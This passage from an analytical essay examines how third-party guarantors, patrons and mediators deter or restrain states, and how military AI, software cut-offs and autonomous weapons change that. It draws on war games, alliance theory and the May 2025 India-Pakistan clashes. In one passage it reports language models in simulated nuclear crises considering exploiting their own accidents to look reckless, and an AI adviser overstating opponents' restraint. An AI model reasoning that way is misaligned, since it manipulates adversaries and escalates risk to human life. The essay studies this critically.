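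An AI adviser could weaken deterrence without recommending war. GPT-5.2's predictions systematically overstated its opponents' restraint. An attack might look worthwhile only if the chance of a guarantor responding is below 20 percent. An adviser that made the same error, estimating 15 percent when the evidence supported 30, would make that attack look worthwhile. An adviser might also omit concessions from its list of options, since the models in the tournament never chose one. A leader who isn't shown that option may not recognize that the threat is meant to make them back down. Governments could reduce both risks by asking for the best case for backing down, and by having people estimate the guarantor's response before they see the AI's estimate.

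### Facing a rival whose AI is unknown

A guarantor also has to decide how hard to respond when it doesn't know how much its opponent relies on AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop games from 2023 that put players in this position. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, led Green, a nuclear power allied with a small state called Orange. Purple, also a nuclear power, had a maritime dispute with Orange. The organizers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever the players did.

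One randomly selected group of players received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other knew only that Purple had such capabilities. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing about 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, satellites and airfields and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

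In the opening crisis, the two groups did not differ significantly in their strategy or in how much pressure they applied. Most players combined diplomacy with other measures and tried to calm the dispute. The groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk throughout.

The difference came in the third round, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose more limited strikes and talked about leaving a way out for both Purple's leaders and its software. Players who didn't know about the AI chose a stronger conventional response, which some defended as escalating in order to de-escalate. A guarantor may strike harder than necessary because it is uncertain about an adversary's AI, so better intelligence on that AI could help contain a war.

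With so few players, the games could easily have missed moderate differences in the earlier rounds. CSIS acknowledges the small sample and wants more players from outside the United States. The result also concerns uncertainty about AI, since every group faced an opponent that had it. The games are still closer to this subject than Payne's tournament, because the players had to protect an ally while avoiding a wider war.

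Some players feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI working from old information and giving worse advice. Others who knew about Purple's AI wanted to disrupt its decision systems to slow the crisis and give people time to respond. Both could be right, because systems may react differently to losing contact. If a network waits for human approval, disrupting it gives people more time, but if its weapons keep following their last instructions, the disruption cuts off the people who could stop them.

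### Acts that nobody chose

A threat can't prevent an act that nobody chose. If a software fault sends an armed drone into a neighbouring country, a third party could not have prevented it by threatening a harsher or more certain response. A fast system makes this worse because it may take several actions before anyone can make a choice.

In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 played against Gemini in the scenario about a government's survival. On turn 19 it chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as strictly limited to military targets. The accident rule then turned these into an attack on Gemini's capital and population centres. A third party's threat could not have prevented that accident, but it might have discouraged the limited strikes that made it possible.

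Under Payne's rules, each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident. At 10 percent, a state that takes ten such actions has a 65 percent chance of at least one accident. If fear of a third party persuades it to take only five, the chance falls to 41 percent. A third party can therefore make accidents less likely by deterring the actions that risk them.

A threat can also affect what happens after an accident. In several games, a model considered exploiting its own accident to appear reckless to its opponent. An outside power could warn a government against doing this and demand that it recall its weapons and explain what happened. Punishing the accident immediately may instead turn a malfunction into a larger war. The injured side might not believe the explanation, and RAND's 2020 war game suggested that machines may miss signs that an opponent wants to de-escalate.

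Many failures will also fall between choice and accident. Zatsepina mainly worries about AI that works as designed but misinterprets the other side's intentions. A government that attacks because of such a mistake has still made a choice, so an outsider's threat may make it hesitate. But if it believes it is about to suffer a nuclear strike, waiting will look worse than almost any punishment the outsider could threaten.

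### Limiting machines in advance

Governments decide before a crisis which decisions to leave to machines, and fear of outside intervention can influence that choice. For example, a state might consider letting its border drones fire without human approval. In this hypothetical case, faster reactions are worth 2 to the state, but there is a 10 percent chance that the drones will hit something that could bring in a guarantor. The guarantor would then have a 60 percent chance of responding, and its response would inflict a loss of 40. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.6 × 40, or 2.4, which is more than the gain of 2, so the state requires human approval, which it would not have done without the guarantor.

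The restraint depends on the guarantor treating the drones' actions as the state's own. If the state expected the guarantor to excuse half of all accidents, the loss would fall to 1.2 and the state would delegate. The state could also disguise deliberate attacks as malfunctions. A guarantor could reduce this problem by holding owners responsible for the damage while responding more mildly to those who quickly stop their machines and hand over the records.

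Schelling's rule that a threat must include a promise also applies here. If the state expects the guarantor to attack it anyway, a mistake by the state's own drones adds little to the danger, so it might as well have the faster weapons.

A threat could also have the opposite effect, since Horowitz expects governments to delegate more when they doubt that their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A government that fears losing those forces or its leaders may also decide to launch on warning, before the enemy's missiles arrive. In the drone example, if the guarantor deployed missiles that could destroy the state's command posts within minutes, fast reactions might become worth 5 instead of 2. The state would then delegate despite the expected loss of 2.4.

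Conventional war could create similar pressure. Horowitz notes that a government may fear losing so quickly that it has no time to think about its nuclear weapons. The danger is greatest where the same command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, since an outsider's strikes on one would threaten the other. But nuclear states have long planned for conventional defeat, and mobile missiles and submarines are still hard to find and destroy all at once. Faster detection could also give leaders more time to decide.

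Evidence from particular countries fits Horowitz's theory but doesn't establish it. American officials, who have reason to trust their submarines, have shown little enthusiasm for automating nuclear decisions. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Russia, which considers itself weaker in conventional forces, has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than countries with safer arsenals.

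But Russia and North Korea are both autocracies, and Horowitz argues that autocrats may also want such machines because they distrust their soldiers, who might disobey an order or turn on the government. If distrust is the main motive, an outsider can't remove it by leaving the country's nuclear forces secure. China complicates both explanations because it is an autocracy with a smaller arsenal than the United States, yet it joined the statement on human control. But a statement is easy to make, and nobody outside China can check how its systems work.

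The argument that fear of intervention limits delegation is therefore plausible but unproven. It is strongest for conventional weapons in a limited war, where a government can slow down without risking its survival. In a nuclear crisis it is weakest, because a threat severe enough to frighten the government may also convince it that it has no time to slow down.

### Russian ideas of deterrence

The argument also depends on a government responding to a threat by holding back. The Russian term usually translated as deterrence, *sderzhivanie*, means something closer to restraining. Zatsepina explains that it covers military and non-military measures, in peace and in war, and includes acting early to limit what an opponent can do. Instead of restricting its own autonomous weapons, a Russian government that feared NATO intervention might therefore try to restrain NATO, for example by disrupting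 NATO satellites or raising the readiness of nuclear forces.

Each side could then misread the other. NATO might see a disruption of its satellites as the start of an attack when Russia meant it as a warning to stay out. Software trained on Western assumptions about deterrence could make the same mistake faster and report it with too much confidence. Russian software could likewise classify reinforcements meant to reassure Estonia as preparation for an offensive.

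Russia's 2024 policy document on nuclear deterrence also calls for keeping opponents unsure of the scale, time and place of retaliation. In the scenario used in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, by contrast, Putin announces exactly what will trigger an automatic launch. Their results suggest that Moscow might gain by being more explicit, but if it named a precise trigger, NATO would also learn what it could safely do. Russia might prefer to hint that some of its systems are automatic without saying which.

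Such hints would make it harder for a third party to reward restraint, because the third party could not see whether Russia had limited its automated systems. Zatsepina relies on doctrine and official statements and makes no claim about how Russia actually uses AI in its nuclear forces. In 2021, experts at a research centre of the Russian defence ministry recommended using AI to analyse the political and military situation while leaving the final decision on nuclear use to officials.

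## Restraining a client or two rivals

An outside power may worry more about what its own client will do than about the client's enemy. It may also want to stop two rivals from fighting without wanting either to win. In both cases its support gives it leverage, because a government that needs outside help will hesitate to start a war it might have to fight alone.

### Keeping two rivals unsure

Timothy Crawford coined the term pivotal deterrence for a third party's attempt to keep two rivals from fighting by leaving each unsure whom it would support. Knopf's 2006 review of Crawford's book, *Pivotal Deterrence*, describes two threats that the third party, or pivot, can make. If state A would go to war only with the pivot's help, the pivot can threaten to stay neutral. If A would fight as long as the pivot stayed out, the pivot has to threaten to join A's rival, state B. But the pivot must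 also discourage B from attacking, and a promise to defend B may persuade it that attacking is safe.

Crawford's answer is for the pivot to leave both rivals unsure which side it would join. Suppose rivals A and B would each gain 10 from a war but lose 40 if the pivot joined the other side, so a 20 percent chance of facing the pivot is enough to deter either one. Each would blame the other for starting the war, and both think the pivot is 30 percent likely to join A, 30 percent likely to join B and otherwise neutral, so neither attacks. A firm promise to B would still deter A, but B would no longer have reason to fear the pivot.

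Ambiguity about what the pivot would do is less able to deter both rivals as war becomes more attractive. If new weapons raised each side's gain to 40, deterring both would require each to see a 50 percent chance of facing the pivot. They would then have to believe that the pivot was certain to intervene and equally likely to join either side. If the gain rose above 40, no shared belief could deter them both.

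According to Danilovic's 2004 review of the same book, Crawford also thinks the strategy can work only if the rivals fear each other more than they fear the pivot. The pivot must be at least as strong as they are, prefer the status quo, and believe that both rivals want to change it and would fight if assured of the pivot's support. Even then, Crawford expects the strategy to fail if either rival can find another useful ally.

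Crawford counts Cyprus in the 1960s as a success. Greece and Turkey came close to war over the island, but both belonged to NATO and neither had a good substitute for American protection. In June 1964 President Johnson warned Turkey that its allies might not defend it if an invasion of Cyprus brought in the Soviet Union. Turkey called the invasion off, though it did invade ten years later.

Britain's policy in July 1914 is one of the failures. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, refused to promise Germany neutrality or to guarantee support to France and Russia. Many historians blame this vagueness for the war. Crawford thinks that Grey was attempting pivotal deterrence and that it restrained France and Germany somewhat in the last days of the crisis. But France had Russia as an ally and Germany had Austria-Hungary, so neither depended enough on Britain.

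Ambiguity can also encourage what Crawford calls a blame game, in which each rival tries to provoke the other into escalating so that the pivot will hold the other responsible. Autonomous weapons could make this easier. If a government knew that a rival's autonomous patrol boats would fire on any vessel within 500 metres, it could send a boat to 490 metres and publish video of the attack.

In a 2001 article for Brookings, Crawford found a related problem in Kosovo. In October 1998 NATO threatened Serbia with air strikes, and Serbia agreed to withdraw or stand down most of its forces there. The ceasefire then depended on stopping the Kosovo Liberation Army, the Albanian insurgents, from provoking Serbia, and NATO failed to do that. Crawford argues that NATO had to deter both sides but had an effective threat against only Serbia, though the article does not treat their violence as morally equivalent.

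### Whether other backers help or hurt

Zagare and Kilgour (2006) appear to reach the opposite conclusion about other allies in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*. In their game, a challenger can make a demand of a weaker state, the protégé, which either concedes or holds firm. If the protégé holds firm, its defender decides whether to support it. If the defender supports it, the challenger must back down or fight. Otherwise, the protégé has to give in and may also leave its defender for another ally.

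Zagare and Kilgour give the defender a value of 2 for losing the dispute but keeping the protégé, 1 for fighting, and 0 for losing the protégé. Suppose the challenger is sure to fight, and let p be the chance that an abandoned protégé would change sides. Supporting the protégé is worth 1 to the defender, and abandoning it is worth 2(1 − p), so the defender supports it if p is greater than one half. A challenger that knows this makes no demand, so the protégé's ability to leave protects it.

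The two arguments are easier to reconcile than Zagare and Kilgour suggest. In their game only the challenger can start a crisis, while Crawford's pivot also has to worry that its protégé might start one. A protégé that could turn to another backer always holds firm in the game, which helps deter its enemy but can also make it harder for its patron to restrain.

Zagare and Kilgour also dispute Crawford's reading of 1914. They doubt that Germany would have backed away from war with France merely because it lacked Austria's help, or that France would have behaved very differently without Russia. In their view, Grey's policy failed because Germany preferred fighting to backing down, and ambiguity can't deter such a state. Their argument is more convincing for Germany than for France, whose main reason for being involved in a Balkan quarrel was its alliance with Russia.

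### Emboldened clients

A patron with a single client faces the same conflict between deterring an enemy and restraining the client. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, treats it as a choice between the risks of entrapment and abandonment. Firm support may make the client less willing to compromise, much as concessions may embolden an enemy. An explicit commitment gives the patron the most leverage over the enemy but reduces its leverage over the client, which is greatest when the commitment is vague.

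In Snyder's account, a patron has to restrain its ally without driving it away and deter the opponent without provoking it. It could send a stern message to one government and a conciliatory one to the other, but such messages leak. Snyder thinks a mixture of firmness and restraint can produce a better result than either alone. The mixture also risks a worse result, because both governments may misread it.

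Benson, in *Constructing International Security*, describes the ally's response as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a client could send drones to destroy a rival's radar stations and values the raid at 5. There is a 30 percent chance that the rival will answer with full-scale war, in which the client would lose 20 if it fought alone and 8 if its patron helped. Without a patron, its expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6, so it does not attack. With a guarantee, its expected loss falls to 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so it launches the raid.

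If the client is unsure whether its patron will help, its decision to raid depends on the chance of help, g. The expected loss from the raid is 0.3 × (20 − 12g), which is below 5 only if g is above about 28 percent, so the client holds back if g is lower. In the earlier example, the client's enemy holds back if it sees at least a 20 percent chance that the patron will fight. A patron that both sides think is 25 percent likely to intervene would therefore restrain its client and deter the enemy.

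Benson uses the same 25 percent figure to illustrate an ambiguous guarantee, and notes that a treaty can create such uncertainty by leaving the decision to an outside body. But only a narrow range of probabilities works in this example. If better drones raised the value of the raid from 5 to 5.5, a 14 percent chance of help would be enough to tempt the client, and no probability of help would both restrain the client and deter its enemy.

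A patron can avoid this trap by promising help only if its client did not start the war. Benson counts 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter threats to their members. Of these, 139 required members to fight only if an outsider began the conflict, 74 promised help whatever happened, and 46 left open whether members would fight.

Such a condition works only if the patron can tell who started the war. In the drone example, suppose the patron is 90 percent likely to help a client it considers innocent and never helps one it considers guilty. The client refrains from the raid if it thinks its chance of fooling the patron is less than about 30 percent. Drones that nobody can trace, or that their owner can plausibly say malfunctioned, would raise that chance.

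The United States faced this difficulty in 1954, when Communist China began shelling Quemoy, a small island near its coast held by Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists. Washington wanted to protect Taiwan, Chiang's main territory, but both sides started skirmishes around the offshore islands, and outsiders could not easily tell who was at fault. President Eisenhower signed a treaty that covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores and allowed other territories to be added by later agreement. The United States kept the right, in secret notes, to decide whether to help Chiang, while Eisenhower and his secretary of state boasted that they would not hesitate to use nuclear weapons against China.

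Thomas Schelling objected that an enemy who can see a loophole will take the threat less seriously. Benson replies that this objection overlooks Chiang, who might have used an unconditional promise to draw the United States into a war on the mainland. Benson expects patrons to add conditions or ambiguity when they disagree with the client about how to settle the dispute and when they can't easily observe who provoked whom. Strong patrons have more reason for caution because their help is worth more to a reckless client. They can't solve this problem by promising only a little help, because once in the war they would want to win it.

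Evidence that guarantees embolden clients is mixed. Leeds and Johnson found that members of defence pacts were no more likely than other states to attack. In a doctoral dissertation on bilateral defence pacts since the Second World War, Leppo found that deeper alliances were associated with more conflict, but could not say whether they encouraged risk-taking or whether governments had formed them because they expected trouble. Benson's count may help reconcile these findings, because most pacts limit when members must fight, and those limits may partly explain why members were no more likely to attack.

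Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2014), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, agree that allies take more risks when they don't bear the full consequences, but argue that this can strengthen deterrence. A client that is willing to stand its ground is harder to bully. A patron therefore has to discourage its client from attacking without making it too timid to resist an attack on itself.

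If conditions and warnings fail, the patron may have to break its promise. Rubin argues that this is justified when an ally has good reason to think entrapment is imminent and highly likely, and has no other way to reduce the danger. Patrons therefore have a reason to try lesser pressure first, such as withholding a particular weapon or a stream of intelligence.

### Proxy wars and the missing superpower war

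In Kempkey and colleagues' account of how smaller wars spread, the patrons are great powers that support opposite sides. They write the risk of a great-power war as a product of four terms:

conflict rate × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation).

The conflict rate is how often smaller wars occur. Involvement is the share that draw in great powers on opposing sides, escalation is the share of those in which pressure for a direct clash builds, and de-escalation is the share of such crises that someone defuses. Kempkey and colleagues describe the result as the probability of a great-power war given a smaller war. Since the formula includes the conflict rate, the result makes more sense as the expected number of great-power wars over some period.

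If 20 of 40 smaller wars involve opposing great powers, and a fifth of those 20 lead to a dangerous crisis, there are four crises. If 95 percent of crises are defused, the expected number of great-power wars is 4 × 0.05, or 0.2. If 80 percent are defused, the expected number rises to 0.8.

None of the dozens of proxy conflicts during the Cold War led to a direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues believe that the risk was high and that governments managed it successfully, though sometimes only barely. They cite the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, when American forces went on a heightened nuclear alert, and the 1,152 moderately serious false alarms that American early-warning systems produced between 1977 and 1984.

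The record alone can't settle this, because skilful management and low pressure can both produce a record with no great-power war. In the example with four crises, a 95 percent de-escalation rate would give an 81 percent chance of no such war, and even an 80 percent rate would give a 41 percent chance. At the 95 percent rate, the expected number of great-power wars would be 0.2. It would also be 0.2 if each of the 20 wars had only a one in 50 chance of turning dangerous and leaders defused just half of the resulting crises.

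The other evidence gives only partial support. The false alarms concerned the superpowers' own nuclear forces, and most had nothing to do with a proxy war. Huth's 58 crises, which Kempkey and colleagues also cite, go back to 1885. Korea fits poorly with the claim of a clean record, because Chinese and American armies fought each other there for more than two years. It counts as a success only if the aim was to avoid a war between the two superpowers. Still, the 1973 alert and the quarrel in Washington over extending the Korean War into China show that the pressure was sometimes real.

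Kempkey and colleagues credit four conditions with keeping it under control.

| Condition | How it helped | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Direct communication | Washington and Moscow built channels over decades of crises | Fabricated messages and video could make leaders doubt what they hear, though AI could also help to check it |
| Hours in which to decide | Leaders could question a report before responding | Autonomous weapons and faster targeting leave less time, while better early warning could return some of it |
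| Slack between patron and client | A patron could disown what its client did, and its rival could accept the excuse | Shared intelligence and software tie the patron more closely to each strike |
| Recognized nuclear limits | Each side knew roughly what the other would not tolerate | A machine could strike a great power's forces by mistake |

The third condition concerns principal–agent slack, the economists' term for the room that someone acting for another has to depart from instructions. A patron usually wants to reduce this slack, but it was useful in a proxy war because the patron could truthfully say it had not ordered the attack if its client shelled the wrong village. That denial becomes harder to believe if the patron's satellite found the target and its software recommended the strike.

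AI's effect on nuclear limits is the most speculative. A drone might destroy a radar that the drone's operators didn't know was part of a great power's nuclear warning system, but this could happen without AI. Whether AI made it more likely would depend on what information the software had and who checked the targets it selected.

Kempkey and colleagues themselves raise the serious counterargument that proxies can keep great powers apart. Russia used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and tension with NATO rose far more steeply after Russia invaded openly in 2022. A deeply involved great power may also take more care to hide its role. Involvement and escalation would then partly offset each other, so an analyst could not raise one term in the formula without changing the other.

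They conclude that proxy conflict with AI is "somewhat likely" to make great-power war more probable, but that the increase may be small. They are more confident about the direction of the change than its size. The forecast also assumes that smaller states and armed groups will obtain capable AI. If they obtain it slowly, the predicted effects would come later.

### What a patron can switch off

Besides withholding ammunition, a patron that supplies AI can stop sending satellite images, disable targeting software, close the client's cloud account, refuse access to a new model, or stop updating drone software. These measures take effect at different speeds. Shells already delivered still work after shipments stop, but a target list based on yesterday's satellite images is soon out of date. A drone without updates keeps flying, though the enemy will eventually learn how to jam it.

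Europe depends on the United States for much of this. The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says* reports that in May 2026 Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander responsible for modernizing the alliance's forces, said Europe had no viable alternative to Maven, the Palantir system that NATO had also adopted. At Ankara, the allies promised to make their AI models and military cloud work together. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* warns that if the common standards rest on American software, the allies will gain compatibility by becoming more dependent on that software.

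British politicians discuss this as the danger of an American "kill switch". War on the Rocks reports that some fear relying more on an ally they no longer trust. It distinguishes a deliberate shutdown from an accidental failure of foreign technology, and adds that British officials can test the leading American models only as long as the companies let them. In December 2025 the Ministry of Defence awarded Palantir a £240 million contract without competition, according to UK Parliament's *Government contract with Palantir Technologies* (2026), a motion signed by 37 members.

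In July a House of Commons committee warned that Britain could lose important technology "at a whim" (Times Higher Education, *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'*, 2026). The government has nonetheless moved closer to Washington, announcing a partnership on AI and autonomous systems in September. Tinline argues that Britain can develop its own advanced military technology without giving up the American alliance (*UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, 2026).

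In a study published on 24 November 2026, Estonia's International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) takes a harder line, arguing that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States, especially the advanced models needed to coordinate operations on land, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would follow principles both sides accepted. According to ICDS, Washington now puts speed first and rejects many of the limits that Europeans want to keep. Buyers may therefore face changes in the rules these weapons follow as well as in the terms of access.

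This dependence lets a patron restrain an ally, but it could also make the ally's own promises to protect others less believable. Some American clients make such promises, including Britain, which has troops in Estonia. If Moscow thought Washington could disable the software those troops relied on, it might doubt that Britain would fight without American approval.

### Cut-offs in practice

The clearest wartime case involved intelligence. After President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, the United States paused military aid to Ukraine and, on 5 March, restricted the intelligence it shared. AP's *Ukraine will struggle to strike targets inside Russia without US intelligence* (2025) reported that experts thought Ukraine could manage without new weapons for at least a few months, but that the loss of intelligence immediately made it harder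 for Ukraine to track and hit Russian forces.

Accounts differ on what intelligence the US withheld. *Even a brief pause in the flow of US arms and intel* (2025), a Defense One article, quotes a source as saying that the restriction covered only information collected over Russian territory. An Economist reporter said it also cut a link used for alerts and targeting data for HIMARS, Ukraine's American-made rocket launchers. The narrower restriction would mainly have limited Ukraine's attacks, while the wider one would also have weakened its defences.

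On 11 March, at talks in Jeddah, Ukraine said it was ready to accept an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States immediately agreed to resume aid and intelligence sharing. The director of national intelligence confirmed the next day that sharing had resumed, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms*. The timing suggests the pressure worked, although Ukraine also had other reasons to repair relations with Washington.

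Russia did not accept the 30-day ceasefire. Its forces had retaken about 110 square miles of Kursk, the Russian region that Ukraine had partly occupied, between the Oval Office meeting and the talks in Jeddah, according to the Washington Examiner's *Did the US intel and military support pause lead to Russia's Kursk advance?*. Meduza's *'Especially problematic'* (2025) reports that Ukrainian soldiers said the lack of American intelligence was a particular problem there. The pause in American support probably helped Russia, but Ukraine was already under pressure in Kursk, so nobody can say how much of the land it lost because of the pause.

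Companies can also withdraw support. In September 2025, during the war in Gaza, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. The newspaper said the unit had moved its data elsewhere soon after the first report. Microsoft's withdrawal therefore probably gave the unit little reason to change what it was doing.

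Anthropic tried to restrict a much stronger client by refusing to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In March 2026 the Defense Department responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, 2026). The war against Iran, in which commanders were using Claude, continued. A supplier may be able to rule out particular uses of its product, but a government it depends on can punish it for doing so.

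On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This alarmed Europe more than any other event, though it was not a wartime cut-off. The company could not easily separate foreigners from Americans, so it shut the models off for everyone, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. In *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, Key (2026) notes that the disruption was slight because Fable had been available for only a few days, and compares dependence on American AI with Britain's reliance on American support for its Trident nuclear missiles.

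Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks the reaction was excessive. Reiners argues that the order was a hasty response to reports that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, and that a government that wanted to coerce its allies could do so without hurting some of its most profitable companies. This is a good reason not to expect such shutdowns often, but in a war Washington might accept a commercial loss to stop an ally from escalating. Reiners also reports that the European Union asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not receive even an informal promise.

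### What limits the leverage

Cutting off a client is less effective if the client can replace what it has lost. A client that has downloaded an open-weight model, whose files anyone can run on their own computers, can keep using it after the developer withdraws support. Reiners considers Chinese models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi comparable to American ones and much cheaper to run. The best American models are some months ahead, but an army may not need the best model to sort drone video. The army would still need computers to run the model, and a model can't replace satellites that supply images.

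Local production reduces dependence further. Ukraine, which had much to lose from the 2025 pause, now supplies others. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner in Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, which lets Britain train military AI on battlefield data. Even during the pause, a Ukrainian official told the Daily Herald that Washington had learned a great deal from watching Ukraine use HIMARS. A patron that relies on a client's data or factories will be more reluctant to cut that client off.

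Clients can also change suppliers. Three military governments in the Sahel expelled French forces and turned to Russia, and at least six foreign states have given material support to the sides in Sudan's civil war. Kempkey and colleagues expect cheap drones to make such changes easier, because a new patron can send fewer soldiers and less equipment. This matters because, according to Crawford, a pivot succeeds only when the rivals have nowhere else to go. A patron that uses its leverage often may weaken it, since each cut-off gives clients another reason to look for alternatives.

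The greater danger is that the enemy takes advantage of the cut-off. With the earlier figures of 10 for the gain and 40 for the loss, an enemy that thinks the patron is 25 percent likely to fight does not attack. The patron then withholds intelligence to restrain its client. The enemy expects an easier victory, worth 14, and takes the quarrel as a sign that the patron is only 15 percent likely to fight. Deterring the enemy now requires a likelihood of 26 percent (14/54) instead of 20 percent, so it attacks. A threat to cut off support may also be hard to believe if the client's defeat would hurt the patron more than its escalation.

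A patron could reduce this danger by withholding only what the client needs to attack. It could keep warning the client of incoming missiles while refusing to provide coordinates for targets deep in enemy territory. Software makes finer limits possible, such as a targeting system that accepts only targets on one side of a set line. This would enforce the kind of condition that Benson found in treaties, and no one would have to decide afterward who started the war.

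But the distinction is not always clear, because a client may need to bomb an airfield to stop the aircraft that take off from it. Finer control gives the patron more power to restrain its client, but also makes it more responsible for what it permits. If the patron's software can reject a target, the enemy may treat every strike that goes through as one the patron approved. That would make the client's attacks harder to disown than they were for patrons in the Cold War.

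## Outside mediators in a crisis

An outside power can help stop a fight between states that don't depend on its weapons or software. It can carry messages, vouch for what each side says it will do, and give or withhold political support. India and Pakistan have relied on this kind of help in several crises, most recently during four days of missile and drone attacks in May 2025.

### Brokered bargaining

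Moeed Yusuf, in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments*, uses the term "brokered bargaining" for crisis bargaining among two regional nuclear rivals and a stronger third party, usually the United States. Each rival wants to win the dispute but can't risk defying the third party completely, because the third party could turn the crisis decisively against it. The rivals therefore alternate between raising the fear of war, so that the third party will put pressure on the other side, and showing restraint to win the third party's favour. The third party cares more about ending the crisis than about who gains from it, and offers support in return for restraint.

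South Asian Voices' *Maintaining Nuclear Peace Through Third Parties* describes a model that builds on Crawford's pivotal deterrence, in which two rivals hold back because neither knows whom the outsider would support. But a mediator can influence even a government that is certain no foreign army will intervene, as long as that government wants the mediator's backing or needs its help to communicate with the enemy.

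Suppose two governments are exchanging strikes, and each expects to lose 4 from another round. A government that stops would lose nothing if the enemy also stopped, but 10 if the enemy struck again, because it would suffer the attack and look beaten. If it thinks the enemy is 50 percent likely to stop, it expects to lose 5 by stopping, so it keeps fighting. It would do better to stop if it thought the chance was above 60 percent. A mediator who convinces both governments that the chance is 80 percent reduces each one's expected loss from stopping to 2, and can end the fighting without threatening either of them.

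The rivals need this help because they often refuse to talk to each other. After an attack on India's parliament in December 2001, India blamed Pakistan and mobilized nearly 800,000 troops. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, recount that the two armies did not use their hotline and that the countries communicated almost entirely through public statements or other governments. Washington assured Pakistan that India would not attack. In return, Pakistan began a crackdown on militant groups, which gave India something to show for its mobilization, and American officials then pressed India to hold back. Pakistan also had some leverage, because the United States needed its help in Afghanistan. Tensions rose again after another attack in May 2002, but India moved its troops away from the border that October without going to war.

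A mediator can also make an attack more likely if one side expects the mediator to restrain the other. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, and American officials spoke of India's right to defend itself. India then bombed a site at Balakot, well inside Pakistan. Yusuf and Zeb think the American position encouraged India to attack. Pakistan retaliated without telling Washington first, shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. American officials then made de-escalation their priority, and Pakistan released the pilot.

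Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser for part of 2019–22, and his paper with Zeb tends to present Pakistan as the more restrained side. An Indian diplomat who served in Islamabad during the 2019 crisis says instead that Pakistan released the pilot because India had threatened to fire missiles. Both accounts could be partly right, because a frightened government may still want a mediator to give it a respectable way out.

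### The fighting of 7–10 May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist destination in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and accused India of staging the attack to justify using force. India suspended the treaty that divides the rivers of the Indus basin between the two countries, and Pakistan warned that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war.

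*Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructed what followed. The Stimson Center published it less than three weeks after the ceasefire. McClafferty's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026), a report for the British think tank BASIC, added interviews with 30 experts, former diplomats and former military personnel from both countries.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it linked to terrorism. Five were in Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and two were in Pakistani Punjab, close to the boundary with Indian-administered Kashmir. The other two were in cities deeper in Punjab, Pakistan's heartland, where India had not struck so far in since 1971. Indian forces used precision artillery, drones and, for the first time against Pakistan, cruise missiles. They avoided military targets to show restraint, which left Pakistan's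 air defences intact. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets that night, and Clary found evidence for up to four.

The following night Pakistan appears to have sent drones and missiles toward fifteen targets in western and northern India, which the Indian government named. On the morning of 8 May India responded with drones aimed at Pakistani air defences, and said it had disabled a radar in Lahore. The two countries had now used drones to damage each other for the first time.

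Indian officials said India's response matched Pakistan's attack in kind and intensity. But Pakistan's military had publicly denied attacking, so many Pakistanis saw India's strike as new aggression. Even Pakistanis who accepted India's account might have thought that attacking Lahore and Karachi, Pakistan's two largest cities, went well beyond sending drones at smaller Indian cities.

A similar exchange took place on the night of 8–9 May. Indian newspapers later reported that most of Pakistan's drones were cheap and basic, perhaps intended to clutter radar screens and reveal where India's air defences were. India said it had destroyed another radar. Its choice of targets was limited, but each radar it destroyed made a larger air attack easier, so these restrained strikes were also a threat.

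The heaviest attacks came early on 10 May. India struck at least eleven sites, most of them airbases. One was Nur Khan, which is next to Pakistan's capital and in the same large military area as the headquarters that plans for the country's nuclear weapons. Pakistan sent larger drones and, for the first time, fired conventional ballistic missiles at India. Satellite images confirm damage at most of the Pakistani airbases India named, but show no clear damage in India.

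It is uncertain which side began this last round. McClafferty says India's strikes began at 1:40 a.m. Indian time, but Indian officials gave the same time for the start of Pakistani missile attacks on Indian bases. Clary doubts that either side could have been sure which of them was responding to the other.

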